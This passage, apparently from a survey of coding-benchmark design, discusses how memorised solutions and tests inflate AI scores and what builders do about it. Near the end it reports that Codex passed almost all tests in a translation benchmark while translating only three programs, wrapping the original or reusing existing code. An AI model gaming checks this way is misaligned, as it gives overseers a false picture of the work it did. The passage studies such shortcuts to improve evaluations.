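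Whether the data ends up in training depends on the provider's policy. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) ruled out this kind of leak in its experiments because OpenAI's documentation said the company trained on conversations from its website but not on requests sent by other software. Other providers may have different policies, and a benchmark builder has to trust that the provider follows its policy.

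A builder can let any provider see the feedback tests without exposing the held-out tests to it. In SplitBench, the agent stops before the Oracle releases the first test input, and the container that receives the input has no network connection.

A transcript can undermine the held-out tests even if it doesn't contain them. The transcript of a successful run pairs the task description with code that passes. If a later model trains on that transcript and memorises the code, it can pass the held-out tests without having seen them. Yang and colleagues found that this pairing raised scores.

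Dan and colleagues released 5,778 transcripts of three models working on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Judging by the models' success rates, about 5,400 of them end with passing code. The maintainers' fixes were already public, so the release probably adds little risk. For a benchmark with newly written tasks, though, such transcripts might be the first public solutions.

Withholding transcripts also has a drawback, because Jain and CAISI both needed them to find out how agents had earned their scores. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, which they can do without publishing them.

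### Publishing the held-out tests or keeping them secret

Once the held-out tests are public, later models can train on them and agents with web access can look them up. Deleting the file doesn't remove copies that others have made. In 12 SplitBench passes, the grader kept its own copy of the answers secret, but the attacker used only published answers that it had either remembered from training or found online.

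Published tests usually become less reliable over time. They still work for a model whose training data ended before their release, as long as it can't look them up during the run. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and recommended against using it 18 months later, calling it "increasingly contaminated".

If the tests stay secret, however, outsiders can't rerun the grading or check that the tests are fair. Auditors had to read the tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to find that some checked unstated details. Wang and colleagues revised the hidden tests for 88 of WideSWE's 120 tasks, mostly because the tests would have rejected correct solutions that differed from the original. They released the hidden tests with the benchmark, so anyone can check the revisions and regrade the agents' code, but future models can also train on those tests.

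A builder can reduce this conflict by keeping less of the benchmark secret. SplitBench has to hide only the expected answers, any unreleased test inputs and its random seed. The grading code can be public, so outsiders can check the method. SplitBench also stores each submission's outputs so the operator can recompute a verdict later.

Outsiders would still have to trust the operator about the held-out tests. At the start, a builder could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tests, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the builder then released the tests when the benchmark retired, anyone could check that every model had faced the same ones and look for unfair tests. Any corrections would come after people had already relied on the scores.

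## What builders add to the split

Hiding the held-out tests has no effect on what a model learned before the run. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose fixes were public before the tested models existed. Their protocol stops an agent from looking up a fix, but the model can still reproduce one it saw in training. To keep memorized fixes from affecting the score, a builder has to find tasks the model can't have seen, or change the tasks or their tests.

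### Tasks newer than the model

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and labels each with its date. To avoid testing a model on problems it could remember from training, it scores each model only on problems newer than the model's training cutoff, or newer than its release if the developer doesn't publish a cutoff.

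The dates also let Jain and colleagues follow a model's score from month to month. On problems from the contest site LeetCode, a DeepSeek model's score dropped sharply after August 2023, around the time of its release, and GPT-4o's after October 2023, around its training-data cutoff. If harder problems had caused the drops, both scores should have fallen in the same month.

A model can fit its code to a problem's tests even when the problem is new. In one LiveCodeBench exercise, a model whose program fails receives an error message or a failing test and tries again. Any test the model receives this way becomes a feedback test.

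Selecting tasks by date also leaves few for the newest models. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) has 1,000 data-analysis tasks based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, but only 96 date from after June 2024. On average, pass rates were 3.5% lower on those 96. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With so few tasks, the standard error of each change is about five points, and *DSEffi-Bench* treats the comparison only as a sensitivity check. June 2024 is also too early a dividing line for these models. GPT-5.4 came out after August 2025, when GPT-5 was released, so its training data probably covers both groups of questions.

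### Old code in new repositories

A repository created after the cutoff can contain code from before it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates whether a repository was in a model's training data, using only the model's text output. The tool finds code that recurs within the repository, cuts it off just before a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context, and asks the model to continue. A model that has never seen the repository should seldom produce the right word.

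Suppose such a model would guess each word with probability *P*₀. The probability of at least *k* correct words in *n* independent attempts is

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}.$$

With *P*₀ = 0.1, a model that hasn't seen the code would get six or more out of 20 right only about 1% of the time, so six correct guesses are good evidence that a model has seen it. The tool also gives more weight to words that are rarer and harder to guess.

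Wu, He and colleagues applied the tool to 580 repositories from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. The repositories dated from the last three months of 2023, around or after the reported cutoffs of the three models tested. At the 5% significance level, the tool flagged 68 to 82 repositories (12% to 14%), depending on the model. No more than about 29 would be expected by chance. One flagged repository is a collection of Java course material, and GitHub has hosted a closely similar project under the same name since 2018.

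A model may have been trained on old code in a new repository without having been trained on the answer to a new task there. If a developer copies a 2018 project in 2026 and fixes a fresh bug in it, a model whose training data ends before the fix may have been trained on the original files but can't have been trained on the fix. Cutoff dating therefore protects bug-fixing tasks better than tasks that ask for code the developer may have copied.

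BenchChecker can also filter an old benchmark. If the tool finds that a model has seen a repository, it checks whether the reference solution was still in the project's code just before the model's cutoff. If so, it drops the task. For the leading submission to SWE-bench Verified in October 2025, this left 174 of the 500 tasks:

| Expected time for an engineer | Solved, all tasks | Solved, remaining tasks |
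|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

Wu, He and colleagues emphasise the tasks that take one to four hours, where the success rates of all ten leading submissions fell by at least a fifth. The leading submission solved nine of these tasks, while its overall rate would predict about 11. The filter also left a larger share of hard tasks. At its usual rate for each level of difficulty, the submission would have scored 76.3% on the remaining tasks, so more than half of its 4.1-point drop comes from the harder mix, not from losing familiar tasks.

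The remaining tasks may not be new to the model either. Most of their fixes were public for a time before the maintainers removed or rewrote the code. An older copy of the project or a discussion of the fix could still be in the training data, and the tool doesn't check discussions.

### Private code

Code that was never public should be absent from training data, however old it is. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, on 179 tasks from four private codebases belonging to one company and 77 recent contest problems. It found no clear average advantage for the model developers' own harnesses. The private tasks have reference solutions and hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench.

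For the contest problems, Arjmandi took the latest cutoff among the tested models, 31 January 2026, and added 30 days. Software also checked which model the provider was serving, because a similarly named Gemini model had a later cutoff and would have spoiled the comparison. Asking a model for its cutoff was unreliable, since a DeepSeek model gave three different answers, ranging from July 2023 to July 2024.

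Arjmandi claims only that private ownership and documented cutoffs give no sign of exposure. The private tasks contain canaries, unique pieces of text that a model could hardly produce unless it had seen them, but the study didn't test whether the models could produce them. Private code also becomes less private each time a commercial model works on it, because the provider receives the code sent to the model. And since private software often includes open-source code, the models may have already seen some of it in training.

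A private codebase removes one advantage of memory. About 30 of the 179 tasks require exact internal names, which no model could remember from public code. Arjmandi notes that this lowers scores, but the study did not record which tasks were affected, so nobody can calculate by how much. Outsiders can't identify them either, because the tasks remain private.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 54.3% of the 256 tasks in a first pass. In Cursor's study, it scored 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro with restricted access to the network and project history. Memory may explain part of the difference, but so may the unstated names, the 20-minute limit on each of Arjmandi's runs, or harder tasks.

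### Newly written tasks

Builders without private code can write tasks of their own, but a task that is new to its author may closely resemble a public one. Siddeeq and colleagues therefore compared each of CodeAssay's 185 tasks with all 1,138 tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. They used a function from Python's `difflib` library, which calculates

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where *M* is the number of characters in matching stretches and *T* is the total number of characters in the two texts. Identical texts score 1. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything above 0.70 as a possible copy. The highest similarity was 0.48 for task descriptions and 0.64 for reference solutions, so they found no sign that any task came from either benchmark.

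The measure compares spelling rather than meaning. The maintainer's leap-year rule can be written in two ways:

```python
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

```python
if year % 100 == 0:
    return year % 400 == 0
return year % 4 == 0
```

The two versions give the same answer for every year, but their similarity is only 0.31. A model that remembers either version knows the solution to both tasks. Siddeeq and colleagues accept that their audit can't detect this kind of overlap, and that it doesn't cover other public sources or a company's training data.

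The researchers have also published CodeAssay's tasks, tests and solutions, so future models may train on them. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) recommends refreshing benchmarks continually and generating some tasks with a program. Generated tasks are easy to replace, but if the program only changes the numbers in a template, a model that has learned to solve one version can solve them all.

### New tests from the original program

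A builder can also keep a public program and replace its tests. The original program supplies the right answers, so the builder only needs new inputs.

In *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short programs that use an open-source library, and asked it for 60 test cases per program. They ran every case 20 times with the original library and discarded those that crashed or whose output varied. This left about 40 cases per task on average, with the library's output as the correct answer. The agent has to rebuild the library's functions. It sees four of the cases with their answers, and the rest are held-out tests.

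*ProgramBench* gives the agent a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. Its tests come from fuzzing, or running a program on many varied inputs, which in this benchmark were chosen by AI agents. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate a method for writing such programs, counts 248,853 hidden tests for the 200 programs. On average, the tests for a program run 79.7% of its lines.

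In the calendar library, a builder could run the corrected function on 1800, 2200 and 2400 and record the answers as new tests. A model that remembered only the project's four tests might submit `return year in (2000, 2024)`, which gets 2400 wrong. But a model that remembered the maintainer's line would pass all the new tests, because that line produced the expected answers.

New tests therefore prevent a model from relying on tests it remembers, but it can still reproduce a remembered solution. E2E-SWE's hidden tests were new, but for each of three Claude models, Ding and colleagues found 8 to 13 tasks where the model's code overlapped with the original by more than 75%.

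In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed new tests around the code that agents had submitted. One model looks for requirements that a passing submission may have missed and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second model agrees that the task description requires the behaviour. Because the reference solution passes every test that counts, a submission that copied it could not fail. The researchers checked 4,487 passing submissions from five coding benchmarks, and 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one new test.

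Better tests can increase the share of successes that come from memory. Suppose a model passes 50 tasks, 20 by recalling the reference solution and 30 by working out an answer. If new tests expose faults in ten of the worked-out answers, the model's score falls to 40, and the share of its successes that are recalled rises from 40% to 50%. Although the new score more accurately measures how often the code works, it is a worse guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

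Tests generated from the original program can also have its mistakes as expected answers. In the calendar benchmark, tests generated from the old function would require solutions to treat 1900 as a leap year. This matters less when the task is to reproduce a program exactly, as in RepoZero and ProgramBench.

Agents with access to the original program can also generate many feedback tests. Zhang and colleagues had a testing agent invent inputs and run the original library on them, while a coding agent repaired the new code where its results differed. Two rounds raised a DeepSeek model's success rate on the held-out tests from 26.1% to 42.9% in one harness and from 43.8% to 52.1% in another. The testing agent could by chance invent an input that was also in a held-out test, but the gains are large enough that most of them probably reflect better code.

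### Changing what the program must do

To stop a remembered solution from passing, the builder has to change the task so that the solution is wrong. For the calendar library, the task could describe an invented calendar in which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 300. Then 2100 is a leap year and 2000 isn't, so the maintainer's line fails both held-out tests.

*AlgoBench* (2026) applies this idea to algorithm problems. It changes each problem's constraints so that the original algorithm no longer works, and checks that the tests reject the old solution. The average first-attempt success rate of five models was 16.0% lower on the changed problems than on the originals. Showing the models the most similar original problem helped some and hurt others, since a model could adapt the old solution or copy it too closely.

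The drop isn't a direct measure of memory, because a changed problem may also be harder, and memory can still help with the new version. In the invented calendar, a model that remembers the maintainer's line only has to replace 400 with 300.

*ALIAS* (2026) shows how to separate some of these effects. The study renamed the parts of tasks written in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how systems should behave, and measured how far models' scores fell. Much of the fall came from the grading. After the renaming, one task's grader looked for a property called `Octvcq`, which the task description never mentioned, so a model would have failed whether it remembered the original name or had never seen the task.

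To isolate memory, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different half of the tasks, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They did this for two models and compared how much the renaming hurt on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If the scores on familiar tasks are *S*₀ before the change and *S*₁ after it, and those on unfamiliar tasks are *U*₀ and *U*₁, the extra loss on familiar tasks is

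$$(S_0-S_1)-(U_0-U_1).$$

Suppose renaming lowers the score from 80% to 50% on familiar tasks and from 60% to 45% on unfamiliar ones. The score falls 30 points on the familiar tasks and 15 on the unfamiliar ones, where the model had nothing to remember, so only the 15-point difference is evidence of memory. The earlier study that disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified had a weaker version of this control, because it used different tasks for the unfamiliar group.

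### Changing the programming language

A builder who wants to keep a program's behaviour unchanged can instead require a different programming language. In RepoZero, agents rebuild Python libraries in JavaScript and C or C++ libraries in Rust, without external packages or calls to the original language. A memorized Python solution won't work as is, but its design and algorithms still carry over, and a model that translates well could recall the original and convert it.

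Zhang and colleagues report that the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 54.7% of the JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of the Rust tasks in the better of two harnesses. They don't report how the same models do in the original languages, so we can't tell from the scores how much changing the language reduces the advantage of memory.

In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li and colleagues give agents the complete original program, which removes most of the benefit of remembering it. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent translates code rather than designs a program. Its hidden tests come from the projects' own suites, so a model that remembers the tests' inputs and outputs could use them in any language. RepoZero avoids this problem by generating new tests.

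A translation may already be public too. One of the 21 tasks is to translate jq, a tool for processing JSON data, from C into Go. A Go version called gojq exists, so a model could have been trained on it. The best agent passed only 50.9% of the tests on this task, so it seems unlikely that it recalled gojq completely.

Agents can also pass tests without translating the program, so builders need to enforce the change of language. In a trial on ten tasks, before Li and colleagues explicitly banned shortcuts, OpenAI's Codex passed 99.5% of the tests but translated only three of the programs. It wrote a wrapper that ran the original for five of the others, and used an external library or an existing project for the remaining two.

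### Splitting the tasks as well as the tests

A builder can also publish some tasks and keep others private, then compare a model's scores on the two groups. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Atlas* with 1,000 tasks in which agents use external tools such as search engines and databases. A language model grades each answer against a list of facts. The researchers published a randomly chosen half of the tasks, along with the required facts and an example of how to reach each answer.

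A public/private split divides a benchmark's tasks, whereas a disjoint split divides the tests of a single task into feedback tests and held-out tests. A memorised solution passes both kinds of test, so it leaves no gap between the feedback and held-out scores. But the solution to a public task doesn't usually solve a private one, so a model that has memorised some of the public tasks should score higher on the public set than on the private set.

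In the earlier calculation, memory inflated a score by *m*(*r* − *c*), where *m* is the share of tasks remembered and *r* and *c* are the success rates on those tasks with and without memory. If the public and private halves are equally difficult and memory helps only on the public half, the gap between their scores equals this inflation. If training on the public tasks also helps with the private ones, as it did when Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a benchmark, the gap is smaller than the inflation.

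Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. OpenAI's models had the largest average gap, at 8.4 points, compared with 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open models. Bandi and colleagues warn that the gaps are "not direct evidence of memorization" and use them only to decide what to investigate.

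Their caution is justified. A model that passes 75% of the tasks has a standard error of about 2.7 points on its gap. All 20 models also attempted the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be slightly easier, nearly all the gaps would be positive, which could explain much of the average gap. This explains the differences between companies less well, but one company's models may be better at the kinds of task that fell into the public half.

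A builder could make the comparison more informative by first measuring the gap between public and private scores for models that finished training before the public half appeared. Those models can't have trained on the published tasks, so their gap must have another cause. If it is five points and later models have gaps of 12, the extra seven points are a better reason to suspect exposure than the 12 alone. The private half also has to stay private, or the gap will close as models train on both halves.

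### Which measures close which routes

The table compares these measures with the disjoint split and the isolation described earlier. "Closes" holds only if the builder applies the measure properly, and "until public" means the protection lasts only until the new material is published or reaches a model's developer.

| Measure | Code fitted to feedback tests | Remembered tests | Remembered solution | Answer found during the run |
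|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint split | closes | open | open | open |
| Isolated workspace and grading | open | open | open | closes |
| Tasks newer than the cutoff | open | closes | reduces, since new code may reuse old code | open, since the fix may be online |
| Private code | open | closes until public | reduces, for the same reason | reduces, since the fix may be in the project's history |
| Newly written tasks | open | closes until public | reduces until public | reduces until public |
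| New tests of a public program | closes if held out | closes until public | open | open |
| Changed behaviour | open | closes until public | reduces until public | reduces until public |
| Changed programming language | open | open unless the tests are also new | reduces | reduces |
| Public and private tasks | open | may detect | may detect | may detect |
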